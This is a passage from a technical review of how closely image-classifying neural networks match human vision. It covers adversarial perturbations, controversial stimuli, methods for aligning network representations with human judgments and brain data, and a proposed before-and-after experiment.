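Here R is a regularizer, a penalty that favours some images over others, and λ sets its weight. Without a regularizer, the search can return any image that matches. A smoothing regularizer penalises fine, noisy patterns, which favours images that look natural. An adversarial regularizer favours images that look different from the original photograph.

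The alignment score was the percentage of generated images that looked closer to the original photograph than to the noise the search started from. To score many networks, Nanda and colleagues used LPIPS instead of people. LPIPS is an automatic measure, tuned on human judgments, of how different two images look.

| Network and images | Training | No regularizer | Smoothing | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
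| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 63% | 79% | 0.3% |
| InceptionV3, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 23% | 65% | 3% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 0.3% | 41% | 1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Adversarial | 51% | 46% | 14% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Ordinary | 0% | 16% | 0% |

The choice of regularizer can change both the networks' scores and the apparent gap between them. ResNet-18 leads InceptionV3 by 40 points with no regularizer but by only 14 with smoothing. Nanda and colleagues recommend comparing networks without a regularizer, because smoothing biases the search towards images that make sense to people, and the adversarial regularizer makes almost all networks look equally bad.

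The adversarial column needs some caution because LPIPS was used both to help create the images, by rewarding visible differences, and to measure how different they looked. Averaging the scores over several versions of LPIPS reduces this circularity but doesn't remove it. The surveys of people used only images made without a regularizer, so they can't confirm the near-zero scores.

Those surveys also show that LPIPS is a rough substitute for human judgment. For the adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50, people matched 99.5% of the generated images to the original photograph, while LPIPS matched only 54%. By both measures, adversarially trained networks did far better than ordinary ones, but the two measures ranked the three adversarially trained ImageNet networks differently. People's near-perfect score is consistent with the findings of Feather and colleagues, since matching a distorted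 picture to a photograph on the screen is easier than naming what the picture shows.

Adversarially trained ResNet-18 and VGG16 networks had similar robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 51% and 48%. But people matched 96% of the images built using ResNet-18 to the originals, and only 39% of those built using VGG16. Networks that resist attacks about equally well can therefore differ greatly in what they ignore in an image.

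Experimenters who measure human susceptibility face the same choice when they search for perturbations. They can look for the one that changes the network's output most, or consider only smooth or natural-looking ones, which would probably influence people more. A susceptibility score would therefore have to be reported with the exact procedure that produced the images.

### Making two models disagree

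Ordinary photographs are poorly suited to testing which of two accurate models is closer to human vision. Two networks that each label 98% of test images correctly can disagree on at most 4% of them, so at least 96% of the images can't distinguish between them. A controversial stimulus is an image optimized so that two models confidently classify it differently. If one model classifies the image as a 7 and the other as a 3, and a person sees a 7, the trial counts against the second model.

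Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte make the general case for such images in *Making models disagree to learn how brains compute*, a review published in August 2026. Neural networks are so flexible that very different ones can fit the same data about equally well, according to the Kriegeskorte Lab's announcement of the review, *New Publication* (2026). The review connects the approach to Bayesian optimal experimental design, in which researchers choose the experiment they expect to reduce their uncertainty most. In the Zuckerman Institute interview *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte says that when two models disagree about an image, both can be wrong, because the image may look like nothing at all to people.

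The approach could let researchers compare human susceptibility with far fewer trials. Distinguishing choice rates of 51.5% and 52.5% takes about 39,200 trials per network. If researchers instead searched for pairs of altered photographs that two networks ranked in opposite order, and people's choices matched one network's ranking on 55% of trials, about 780 trials would be enough to detect this preference. The result would show which network was closer to people on those pairs, but not whether either was a close match.

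Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, introduced the method with handwritten digits. For models A and B and digits a and b, they scored an image x by

$$c(x)=\min\{\,p_A(a\mid x),\;1-p_A(b\mid x),\;p_B(b\mid x),\;1-p_B(a\mid x)\,\}$$

Suppose model A gives 7 a probability of 0.9 and 3 a probability of 0.05, while model B gives 3 a probability of 0.8 and 7 a probability of 0.1. The four terms are 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, and the score is the lowest of them, 0.8. The probabilities need not add up to 1, so a model can give a high probability to two digits, or to none. The search started from noise and followed the gradient of a smoother version of this score. The researchers wanted images that scored at least 0.75.

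Researchers can use a controversial stimulus without deciding in advance what it shows. The models disagree about the image, so at least one must be wrong, and people's answers determine which. An ordinary adversarial attack assumes that a small change leaves the right answer the same, which is doubtful when the change makes most people name a different animal.

Thirty people saw 720 controversial images and 100 normal digits, and rated how likely each image was to contain each of the ten digits. Golan and colleagues correlated these ratings with the outputs of nine models. They also estimated lower and upper bounds on the noise ceiling, the best score any model could get. For the lower bound, they correlated each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. For the upper bound, they calculated the best score any single set of predictions could achieve, with each person's own ratings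 included.

The best model had a separate network for generating each digit, and it classified an image by finding the network that could best account for it. Models that only learned to assign labels mostly did worse, and images built to make two of them disagree often looked meaningless to people. All nine models fell short of the noise ceiling.

A second experiment compared seven models that classify CIFAR-10 photographs with 60 people. A hybrid network, trained both to classify images and to judge how typical they were, predicted people's responses best. Two adversarially trained networks came next, and on the controversial images alone they did not differ significantly from the hybrid. The rankings changed on ordinary images. A network first trained on ImageNet did best on photographs, and the label-only models beat the generating model on digits. Which model appears most human-like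 therefore depends on the images used to test it.

Golan and colleagues see the results as a sign that human recognition is partly generative, meaning that the brain tests possible explanations of what produced an image. The experiments make that plausible, but the models also differed in architecture and training. The generative approach that did best on digits also reportedly failed to scale up even to small photographs.

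### Robust networks against one another

When both models were robust, the older method often produced images that people couldn't recognise. Such images reveal a fault in both networks, but little about where the networks' boundary between a lion and a race car lies. Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem in November 2026 by searching only among images from BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet.

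BigGAN turns 128 random numbers and a choice of class into a picture. The researchers let it blend two classes, which added two more numbers to the search. They assigned class A to one classifier and class B to another, and looked for an image x that minimised

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log f_1(A\mid x)-\log f_2(B\mid x)$$

where f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities from the two classifiers. If the first classifier gives "lion" a probability of 0.9 and the second gives "race car" 0.9, the loss is 0.21. If the second probability drops to 0.1, the loss rises to 2.41. The search didn't use gradients. An evolutionary algorithm generated 22 candidates at a time, scored them, and shifted its next batch towards the better ones, for up to 500 rounds. Researchers could therefore apply the method to a commercial model that reveals only its class probabilities.

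The four classifiers were two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L. All were adversarially trained on ImageNet against changes of up to 4 levels out of 255. They form six pairs, and with eight classes, such as lion, tailed frog, race car and container ship, there are 56 ways to assign a different class to each network in a pair. The researchers kept the three most controversial images for each combination of network pair and class assignment, for a total of 1,008 images (6 × 56 × 3).

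Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, so that every image received ten judgments. They chose between the two classes with no time limit and indicated whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They didn't know that the labels were the predictions of rival networks.

| Network | Accuracy under attack | Agreement with people on images targeting it | Agreement weighted by confidence (0 = none, 1 = perfect) |
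|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% | 0.10 |
| ViT-B | 49.7% | 48.6% | 0.02 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% | 0.15 |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% | 0.07 |

The majority choice of the other nine viewers predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so people weren't guessing. On choices people said they were certain of, this figure, the lower bound of the noise ceiling, rose to about 93%, while the networks still matched people's answers only 48.0% to 52.6% of the time. Even on images that all ten viewers classified the same way, no network did reliably better than chance. Weighting by confidence revealed faint agreement with people, but only for the two convolutional networks.

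### Was chance agreement built in?

On every image, the two targeted networks gave opposite answers, and people could choose only between those answers. Each choice therefore agreed with exactly one of the two, so the rates at which people agreed with each of the four networks had to average about 50%.

No network stood out in the real experiment, but Reznik and colleagues showed with a simulation that one could have. They replaced the participants with artificial observers whose choices followed one network's preferences, with enough randomness to reproduce the real noise ceiling. That network matched the observers' choices 85.5% to 87.9% of the time on images made to target it. The other three networks would have had to average about 38%.

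The result shows that none of the four models shares people's category boundaries on these images, but it doesn't measure how much the models differ from people on images in general. Even if all four matched people on nearly every image, a search for the rare images that divided the models would still produce an average of 50%.

Networks that the search did not target give a better estimate of the gap between models and people. The four networks agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images made for other pairs. Across all the images, agreement for 17 more robust networks ranged from 60.7% to 73.2% and averaged 67.3%. Part of the failure on targeted images was therefore specific to the targeted network, much as with metamers.

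The networks' average of 67.3% was well below both the 81.3% agreement between two people who saw the same image and the networks' noise ceiling of 85.9% to 88.1%. The ceiling is higher than the agreement between people because a model can always give the most popular answer. If 90% of people see a lion in an image, a model that answers "lion" agrees with 90% of them, but two randomly chosen people agree only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

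The robust networks also agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so the results don't suggest that they all see images the same way. Reznik and colleagues probably lowered that figure by choosing pictures because they divided robust networks, not people. This biases the comparison somewhat against the networks, but it can't explain why people were so consistent.

Among the 17 networks, agreement with people showed no detectable link with accuracy under attack, accuracy on normal photographs or network size (correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15). With so few networks, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant even in a single test, so the comparison could have missed a moderate link. All the networks were robust, so the comparison also can't show whether adversarial training improves on ordinary training.

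Perturbations from adversarially trained networks can still strongly sway people's judgments. Adversarial training controls a network's classifications only near natural photographs, and Reznik and colleagues' images did not have to be near any photograph. A network could correctly identify which small changes make a dog more cat-like and still put the boundary between lion and race car in a place that makes no sense to people.

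Reznik and colleagues note that they tested only one definition of robustness, the L∞ budget of 4 levels. They used networks that others had trained in different ways, so they can't attribute differences in agreement to architecture. The set of images is also limited to eight classes and the blends BigGAN can produce. People couldn't reject both labels, but they were often certain, which suggests that this mattered less than it did for the noisier images in earlier studies.

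### Whose susceptibility?

Researchers can target a network's particular weaknesses because they have access to the network. If they could target one person's weaknesses in the same way, they might find images that this person classifies differently from everyone else. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took a step in that direction in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* by making images that individual observers classify differently from one another.

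The researchers began with a diffusion model that generates images of handwritten digits, and steered it towards images that either left one classifier uncertain or made two classifiers disagree. People then said which digit they saw. After exclusions, the researchers had 116,715 answers from 246 people about 19,943 images. People disagreed with each other about more than half of the images.

That disagreement could be random variation rather than lasting differences between people, since each image received about six answers and someone who sees a 3 today might see a 5 tomorrow. Wei and colleagues therefore adjusted classifiers to fit the answers. Fitting to the whole group raised prediction accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and fitting to a single person added about 5 more on that person's answers. The individual fit improved predictions for 241 of the 246 people, which random variation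 alone would not easily explain.

For the final experiment, 18 people came to the laboratory and each judged about 500 images. The researchers fitted a model to each person, then used the models of two people at a time to make about 180 new images for each pair. Each image was designed to make the two people see different digits, such as a 3 for the first and a 5 for the second. The share of images on which the two people chose different target digits was about 3 percentage points higher than for the earlier images. Among those images, the share on which each person chose the intended digit rose by about 12 points. The second increase is the better evidence, because random variation would be as likely to swap the two answers as to match them to the intended digits.

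These are modest effects on ambiguous digits, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the images can't capture all human variability, including cultural influences. But the effects raise a problem for any score based on an average person. A choice rate of 52% could mean that a perturbation slightly sways everyone, or that half of the participants choose the predicted picture 60% of the time and the other half only 44%. In the second case, the perturbation pushes many people away from the network's answer, and the network might match one group's vision quite well and the other's badly.

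Pooled data with 96 choices per person can't show which people belong to each group, because chance alone gives a person's measured rate a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Detecting a true rate of 60% in one person takes about 200 choices, which is practical. Detecting 52% takes about 4,900, or roughly ten sessions as long as those in Wei and colleagues' first round. At the smallest perturbation budgets, human susceptibility can therefore realistically be measured only across a population.

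Most of these studies also represent each architecture by one trained copy, whose quirks may come from its random starting weights. Golan and colleagues suggest training several copies and treating each like an individual person, so that researchers compare the spread of responses across copies with the spread across people. To apply this to human susceptibility, researchers would compute perturbations separately on each copy and check whether the differences between architectures were larger than the differences between copies of the same one.

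## Methods for aligning representations, and whether people have tested them

Veerabadran and colleagues propose human susceptibility as a diagnostic and also recommend exploring techniques that align human and machine representations. If a technique makes a network's vision more like ours, perturbations computed on the network should sway people more after the technique is applied than before. Researchers have developed several kinds of alignment technique, and each has improved some measure of agreement with people or brains. The main results in the papers on these techniques don't include that before-and-after test.

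### Fitting a network to similarity judgments

One of the two cited papers is *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, by Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020). Mozer later co-wrote the proposal. The researchers used people's judgments of similarity among 208 bird photographs. In the simplest version of the task, people saw one bird and chose which of two others was more similar to it.

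The researchers ran the photographs through VGG16, an ordinary classifier, and took the 4,096 activity values in the last layer before classification. They predicted people's choices with

$$s(q,r)=z_q^{\top}Wz_r,\qquad P(\text{choose }r_1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(q,r_1)-s(q,r_2))}}$$

Here z is the list of activity values for a photograph, q is the first bird, r₁ and r₂ are the two candidates, and W is a table of weights fitted to the choices. Without fitting, the network's similarities predicted 67.8% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing. An earlier method that could only stretch or shrink each activity value separately reached 78.0%, and the full table reached 90.3%. The best table also allowed similarity to be lopsided, just as people might find North Korea more like China than China is like North Korea.

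The 90.3% accuracy is for new combinations of bird photographs that also appeared in the fitting data, and accuracy fell when the photographs themselves were new. The full table has nearly 16.8 million entries, fitted to about 90,000 comparisons.

There is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use this method with adversarial perturbations. Suppose a matrix A transforms the representation z into Az, and C is the classification layer that turns z into class scores. As long as A is invertible,

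$$Cz=(CA^{-1})(Az)$$

so a new classification layer can undo the transformation completely. The class scores stay the same for every image, and so do the gradients and the perturbations. Agreement with people's similarity judgments could therefore rise a great deal without changing human susceptibility at all.

An attacker could avoid this by targeting the transformed representation directly, for instance by moving a picture of a vase towards the average transformed representation of cats. But the transformation can only reweight features that the frozen network already computes. Suppose a person's weights on three pixels are (1, 0, 1). The network has one feature that responds to the first pixel and another to the second, and its perturbation towards "cat" points along (1, 3, 0). Its cosine similarity with the person's weights is 0.22. Removing the second feature raises this to 0.71, and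 no transformation can raise it further, because no feature in the network responds to the third pixel.

*Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings* (Roads and Love, 2020), the other paper the proposal cites, presents a dataset for scoring networks and does not retrain or transform one. On each trial, a person saw a photograph surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. The dataset has 384,277 of these trials from 5,572 people and covers all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set.

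Roads and Love placed every photograph at a point in an abstract space, with similarity falling off exponentially with distance. They chose the trials that they expected to reduce their uncertainty about those positions most. Random sets of photographs would have wasted most trials, because people have no firm opinion on comparisons such as whether a fire engine is more like a squid or a tiara. The positions predicted 80.7% of the comparisons that people's choices implied. The best of twelve networks predicted 75.2%, and networks that classified ImageNet more accurately did not match people better. The dataset could also be used to train networks, but Roads and Love only evaluated existing ones.

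### One odd-one-out choice in numbers

Later work mostly uses a simpler task. People see three pictures and pick the odd one out, which also identifies the other two as the most similar pair. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, used 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 photographs of objects. If S is the similarity between two images, their model gives the probability that a person will treat images a and b as the pair as

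$$p(a,b)=\frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}$$

where i, j and k are the three images. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the pair that the person actually chose.

Suppose a network has only two features, one for being an animal and one for green texture. It represents a lizard as (1, 2), a leaf as (0, 2) and a dog as (1, 0). Multiplying matching entries and adding them gives a similarity of 4 for the lizard and leaf, 1 for the lizard and dog, and 0 for the leaf and dog. A person picks the leaf as the odd one out. The network gives that choice a probability of

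$$\frac{e^1}{e^4+e^1+e^0}\approx 0.047$$

and the loss is 3.07. Now let a transformation double the animal feature and halve the texture feature. The lizard becomes (2, 1), the leaf (0, 1) and the dog (2, 0). The lizard and dog now have a similarity of 4, and the lizard and leaf only 1. The probability of the person's choice rises to 0.94, and the loss falls to 0.07.

Fitting a transformation to these choices alone has a serious side effect. The photographs in each trial were a random selection, so people's choices mostly reflected broad categories such as animals and food. A transformation can fit such choices well and scramble the finer distinctions. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore added two terms:

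$$\min_{W,b}\;(1-\alpha)L_{\text{global}}+\alpha L_{\text{local}}+\lambda\|W-cI\|^2$$

W and b define the transformation Wz + b. L_global is the odd-one-out loss, and L_local penalises changes to which ImageNet photographs lie close together. The last term keeps W close to cI, which would only rescale the original representation. Here I is the identity matrix and c is the average of W's diagonal entries. α and λ set the relative weights of the three terms.

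The table gives results for a version of CLIP, the network trained to pair images with text.

| Measure | Original network | Fitted to choices alone | Fitted with local structure preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people's odd-one-out choices | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Accuracy after five examples per class | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| Score for detecting unusual images | 90.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |

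The two fitted versions match people's choices equally well but represent images very differently. After the transformation, 76.3% of ImageNet photographs kept the same nearest neighbour with the extra terms, and only 12.2% did without them. A score based on odd-one-out choices therefore barely depends on fine structure. Adversarial perturbations depend on even finer structure, because they move an image much less than the distance to the nearest other photograph.

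The benefits also depended on the network. Networks trained only on ImageNet did not improve consistently on other tasks, perhaps because they lacked the concepts that people use to organise objects.

### Changing the network itself

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, again including Mozer, went further and changed the networks' own weights (*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, *Nature*, 2025). Human judgments are too expensive to collect on the scale needed to retrain a large network, so the researchers first fitted a transformed "teacher" network to the existing odd-one-out choices. It agreed with people on 61.7% of new trials, close to the noise ceiling of 66.7%.

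They then used the teacher to judge sets of three ImageNet photographs. They clustered the photographs by the teacher's representations and used the clusters to choose sets in which two of the three pictures usually had something in common. Each judgment was a set of probabilities, such as 60%, 30% and 10%, instead of a single answer. They trained other networks to reproduce those probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

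To test the result, they collected new human judgments at three levels of detail.

| Type of choice | Networks before | Networks after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36% to 57% | 66% to 69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46% to 63% | 59% to 63% | 66% |
| Across a category boundary | 70% to 94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Networks can score higher than the level of agreement among people because the test compares their answers with the majority's. The largest gains were for broad categories. Before training, one network placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar textures or colours, and afterwards it placed them near other animals. The correlation between the networks' uncertainty and people's response times also rose on broad categories, from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

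The paper reports better robustness on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify and people find easier. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. This is a useful improvement, but it doesn't show how the networks respond to perturbations computed from their own gradients.

This training changes the networks' weights, so it can change their gradients in ways that a new classification layer can't undo. These networks are therefore better candidates for a test of human susceptibility than those with a transformation added on top. Muttenthaler and colleagues also showed people cases where an aligned network and an unaligned one disagreed, and every participant agreed more often with the aligned one. The same comparison with perturbed images would be close to the test the proposal needs.

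### Matching the parts of an image that people use

Similarity judgments show which objects people group together, but not which parts of a picture they look at to recognise them. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared 84 ImageNet networks with people on the location and use of the features that matter for recognition. More accurate networks tended to match people less well. To counter this, the researchers introduced the neural harmonizer, a training method that they report improves both alignment and accuracy.

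The method uses human importance maps from ClickMe, a game in which people click on the regions of a photograph that help them recognise the object. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) describes the training as an extra loss alongside the usual one for recognition. In outline,

$$L=L_{\text{recognition}}+\lambda\,D(M_{\text{network}},M_{\text{people}})$$

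where M is a map of how much each part of the image matters, D measures the mismatch between the two maps, and λ sets how heavily it counts. If a photograph has no human map, only the recognition loss applies. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) applies this training to six networks, including both convolutional networks and transformers, and calls it a partial solution.

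This method acts more directly on the gradient, which an attacker uses, because one common importance map is the size of the network's gradient at each pixel. Moving that map towards the object should discourage the network from relying on the background. But an importance map records only how much a region matters, not which change to it would make the picture look more cat-like. Suppose a person's weights on two pixels are (3, 4) and a network's are (3, −4). Their importance maps are both (3, 4). The perturbation of length 1 that most raises the network's score for the target is (0.6, −0.8), which lowers the person's score for it by 1.4.

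Harmonized training might make targeted perturbations more meaningful, but good agreement with ClickMe maps isn't evidence that it does. For the maps, people clicked on the parts of a vase that make it recognisable as a vase. A perturbation targeting "cat" depends on the gradient for "cat", and nobody has marked which parts of the vase could most easily become cat-like. Linsley and colleagues later attacked harmonized networks, but a comparison with maps can't replace showing people the attacked images.

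### Training on brain activity

Another approach trains a network to match recordings from visual cortex while it learns to classify. Shao, Ren and colleagues (May 2026) describe a growing body of work, using recordings from both monkeys and people, in which this training made networks harder to attack. Their paper, *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tries to explain why.

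The researchers began with small ResNet-18 networks trained to recognise 50 ImageNet categories. An extra objective pushed each network's last layer before classification towards fMRI responses from one of seven regions of the human visual system. The researchers measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation budget. Networks guided by later regions, which are more involved in recognising objects, were more robust than those guided by the primary visual cortex.

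The control networks make this result much more convincing, because any extra objective might make a network smoother and so harder to attack. One control had to match random noise. Two others had to match real brain responses paired with the wrong photographs, which kept the general character of the responses but broke their connection with the images. The networks guided by correctly paired responses were more robust than all of these controls, so the benefit must come at least partly from information in the brain's responses to particular pictures.

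Shao and colleagues then asked whether the networks had become robust by relying on coarser patterns. They measured spatial frequency in cycles per image, the number of times a pattern of light and dark repeats across the picture. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a pattern of 28 cycles repeats every 8 pixels, and one of 56 cycles repeats every 4. Earlier work had found that noise between these two frequencies, a range called the human channel, harms people's recognition most.

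To find which frequencies a network relied on, they attacked it and measured how the power of the perturbations was distributed across frequencies. Among the guided and control networks, the share of power in the human channel correlated at 0.98 with the gain in robustness. The correlation was 0.87 for the share below 3.5 cycles, which covers only very broad patterns, and −0.81 for the share in the finest patterns.

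The next experiment tested whether changing the frequencies a network uses makes it more robust, and found that it mostly does not. The researchers trained new networks on photographs in which they had scrambled the structure outside a chosen frequency range, which shifted the networks towards that range. Networks pushed towards the human channel became less robust, and a stronger push reduced their robustness further. Networks pushed towards coarse patterns became slightly more robust at best, even though their frequency use had shifted much further than that of the brain-guided networks. Pushing networks towards both ranges at once also reduced robustness.

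Shao and colleagues also compared the frequency-trained networks with brain data from one person, using representational dissimilarity matrices for 1,000 photographs, and found that most were about as similar to the brain as an ordinary network. They conclude that a preference for certain frequencies is mostly a by-product of learning brain-like representations. How the networks arrange images of different categories may better explain the robustness, but this study did not test that directly.

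They did not show the perturbations to people. The brain-guided networks are promising for such a test because their perturbations have more power at the frequencies people use. But, as with the self-attention images, people might respond more strongly simply because the patterns are easier to see. The networks pushed towards the human channel would be a good control, since their perturbations also have more power in that range but their representations are not much closer to the brain's. If people responded equally to perturbations from both kinds of network, visibility would probably explain the effect.

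### Learning what images look like as well as what they show

An ordinary classifier learns only the probability of a label given an image, p(y | x). A generative model learns how probable the image itself is, p(x). A joint energy-based model uses one network for both. If f_y(x) is the network's score for class y, the model defines

$$p(x,y)=\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z},\qquad \log p(x,y)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x)$$

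where Z is a constant that makes all the probabilities add up to 1.

Ordinary training uses only the differences between these scores. Suppose a network gives an image a score of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", its only classes. The probability of "cat" is 0.88. If both scores rise by 7, to 10 and 8, that probability stays the same, but in a joint model the image becomes about 1,100 times as probable (e⁷). Generative training also adjusts the overall level of the scores, raising the probability of real photographs and lowering that of images the model generates itself.

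Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained series of eleven such networks with different mixtures of the two objectives:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}_D+\alpha\, g\,\mathcal{L}_G$$

Training maximises this quantity. L_D rewards correct labels, L_G rewards a good model of the images, and g keeps the two at a similar scale. The mixing weight α ranged from 0 (an ordinary classifier) to 1 (a purely generative model). The architecture and training data stayed the same within each series, so the comparison is much cleaner than most tests of generative models against classifiers.

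A mixture did better than either extreme on all six measures of agreement with people. The best value of α was 0.3 for matching ClickMe maps, 0.5 for judging how glossy a surface looks, 0.6 for judging which of two distorted image patches is closer to an original, and 0.8 for reproducing people's uncertainty about ambiguous photographs. The best mixtures had a shape bias of nearly 0.7, compared with about 0.96 for people. On the sixth measure, whether networks and people make errors on the same altered images, mixtures did worse than some large image generators.

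The improvement over the ordinary classifier is more informative than the advantage over the purely generative network, because the generative network never learned to assign labels, which several of the measures require.

Perturbations from a mixed network should sway people more, because the network's scores must reflect what real photographs look like, so their gradients should involve more of the structure found in photographs. Golan and colleagues also found that a hybrid of this kind best predicted people's answers to controversial images. However, none of the six measures uses perturbations computed on the networks, and the researchers warn that human alignment doesn't guarantee robustness.

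To save computing power, the eleven ImageNet versions process compressed images instead of pixels. They all share the separate network that compresses the images, and an attacker could exploit its weaknesses. That would make the networks' perturbations look more alike than they should, so anyone who runs the test on these versions will need to allow for this effect.

### Why greater resistance to attack isn't enough

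An aligned network can become harder to attack without its perturbations becoming more meaningful to people. In the toy model, suppose a network's weights for turning "vase" into "cat" are (3, 4), and training shrinks them to (0.3, 0.4) without reducing the margin by which the network favors "vase". The attacker then needs a perturbation ten times as long, but its direction hasn't changed, so a perturbation of any given length influences people exactly as much as before.

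Training can also make people more susceptible to a network's adversarial images without making the network more robust. If training turns the weights from (3, 4) to (5, 0), their length is still 5, so an attacker has to move the image just as far to fool the network. But human susceptibility depends on the direction of the move, which has changed. A perturbation of length 1 now shifts the response of a person with weights (2, 0) by 2 instead of 1.2.

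The networks that Shao and colleagues pushed towards the human channel might be a real example of this. They were easier to attack than ordinary networks, but their perturbations had more power at the frequencies most important to human recognition, so people might respond more to these perturbations.

Some gains in robustness may also reflect a weaker attack. Li and colleagues made networks harder to attack by first passing images through a fixed filter that removed fine detail. Shao and colleagues point out that such a filter also alters the gradients that an attacker follows. This makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from a better representation and how much from giving the attacker less useful gradients.

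### A before-and-after test

The test could reuse the paired choices of the Google team's Experiment 4, with cat and dog as the two targets. The experimenters would make two further versions of a network, training one on people's real similarity judgments and the other, a sham version, equally long on judgments shuffled between sets of images. Without the sham version, any change in human susceptibility could come from the extra training alone. The shuffled brain responses in Shao and colleagues' study served the same purpose.

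All three versions would need new classification layers, trained in the same way on the same photographs. The experimenters would then use each version to perturb the same pictures towards the same targets, with the same limit on perturbation size. Since targeted perturbations from a single network transfer poorly, the experimenters should train several copies of each version and attack the copies together. Both perturbations in a pair should come from the same version.

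The main result would be the perceptual bias for the aligned version minus the bias for the sham version. By the formula used earlier, the experimenters would need about 9,800 choices per version to detect a difference of 2 percentage points. For three versions, that is about 306 people making 96 choices each, before allowing for variation between photographs and people.

Tests with people would be more informative if they included perturbations that should have little effect. Berardino and colleagues, whose earlier work Kamao and colleagues mention, perturbed images along the directions to which a model was most or least sensitive. If alignment has made a network's sensitivities more human, people's responses to these two kinds of perturbation should differ more than they did before alignment. Stronger responses to both would suggest that the new perturbations are merely easier to notice.

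Muttenthaler and colleagues released their aligned networks and training data, so the main costs would be training the sham versions and paying participants. The same procedure would work for brain-guided networks, with shuffled recordings as the sham, and for harmonized networks, with importance maps taken from the wrong photographs. The joint energy-based models need no sham, because they differ from one another only in the training mixture.

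In the *Nature* study, training on similarity judgments raised one network's agreement on broad categories from 36% to 66%. If such training left human susceptibility unchanged, the network would have learned to group lizards with dogs, but not which small changes make a picture look more like a lizard. If susceptibility also rose, and by more than in the sham version, training on people's judgments about whole objects would have improved the network's response to details that nobody had judged. That would be much stronger evidence of a shared representation than either score alone.

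## Surveys of many models, and what validation would require

Researchers usually check a new measure by comparing it with established ones on the same subjects. Nobody can yet do that properly for human susceptibility, because researchers have measured it for only a few networks. Surveys of related measures across dozens or hundreds of networks also suggest that an established measure to check against will be hard to find.

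### Brain-Score and robust accuracy

Hoak and colleagues asked whether networks with more human-like vision are also harder to attack. They measured human likeness with Brain-Score, a public collection of benchmarks for vision models. Its neural benchmarks compare a network's activity with recordings from visual cortex, and its behavioural benchmarks compare the network's answers with those of people or monkeys. Its engineering benchmarks measure performance on tasks such as recognising distorted photographs, so a network can score well on them without resembling people.

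The version published in January 2026 covers 144 networks and 105 benchmarks. The researchers averaged each network's scores within each group of benchmarks and tested how well these averages predicted robust accuracy.

| Perturbation budget, in levels out of 255 | Variance explained by neural scores | By behavioural scores | By engineering scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.4% | 5.7% | 19.4% |
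| 0.5 | 4.0% | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 0.0% | 2.3% |

None of the relationships was statistically significant at the largest budget. Part of the decline may be a floor effect, because if a strong attack brings most ordinary networks close to zero accuracy, few differences between them remain to explain.

In an earlier version, Hoak and colleagues examined 118 networks on 106 benchmarks and reported higher figures of up to 13%, 7% and 27%. They also reported that the neural benchmarks' correlations with robust accuracy stayed steadier as attacks grew stronger, while those of the engineering benchmarks varied from task to task. The later version reports the reverse. The two versions used different correlation formulas and different sets of networks, so it's hard to know what caused the reversal.

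Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better than the averages did. Under the strongest attack, the best neural predictor was how well a network matched responses to natural-looking textures in V2, the second stage of visual cortex. The best engineering predictors all used pictures in which shape and texture conflict, and robust networks more often classified these by shape. Under the weakest attack, some behavioural benchmarks based on silhouettes with distorted shapes also predicted robustness. Distorting the shape impairs recognition more in people than in most networks.

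Some of these correlations may be due to chance. With 105 benchmarks and three budgets, there are 315 of them, and about 16 would be statistically significant even if nothing were related. The correlations also appear to be weak, since the chart's colour scale runs from −0.4 to 0.4 and even a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation in rank.

Hoak and colleagues also found that the robust networks had similar benchmark profiles, while the profiles of the others varied more. They infer that a particular kind of alignment leads to robustness. But their sample included adversarially trained networks, and that training could have produced both the robustness and the similar profiles.

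The survey measured how well networks resist attack, without testing people on the attacked images. Its largest perturbation budget, 1 level, is half the smallest that Veerabadran and colleagues used with people. The correlation between Brain-Score and robust accuracy was weak, but a correlation of any strength would therefore not be evidence for or against human susceptibility as a measure of alignment.

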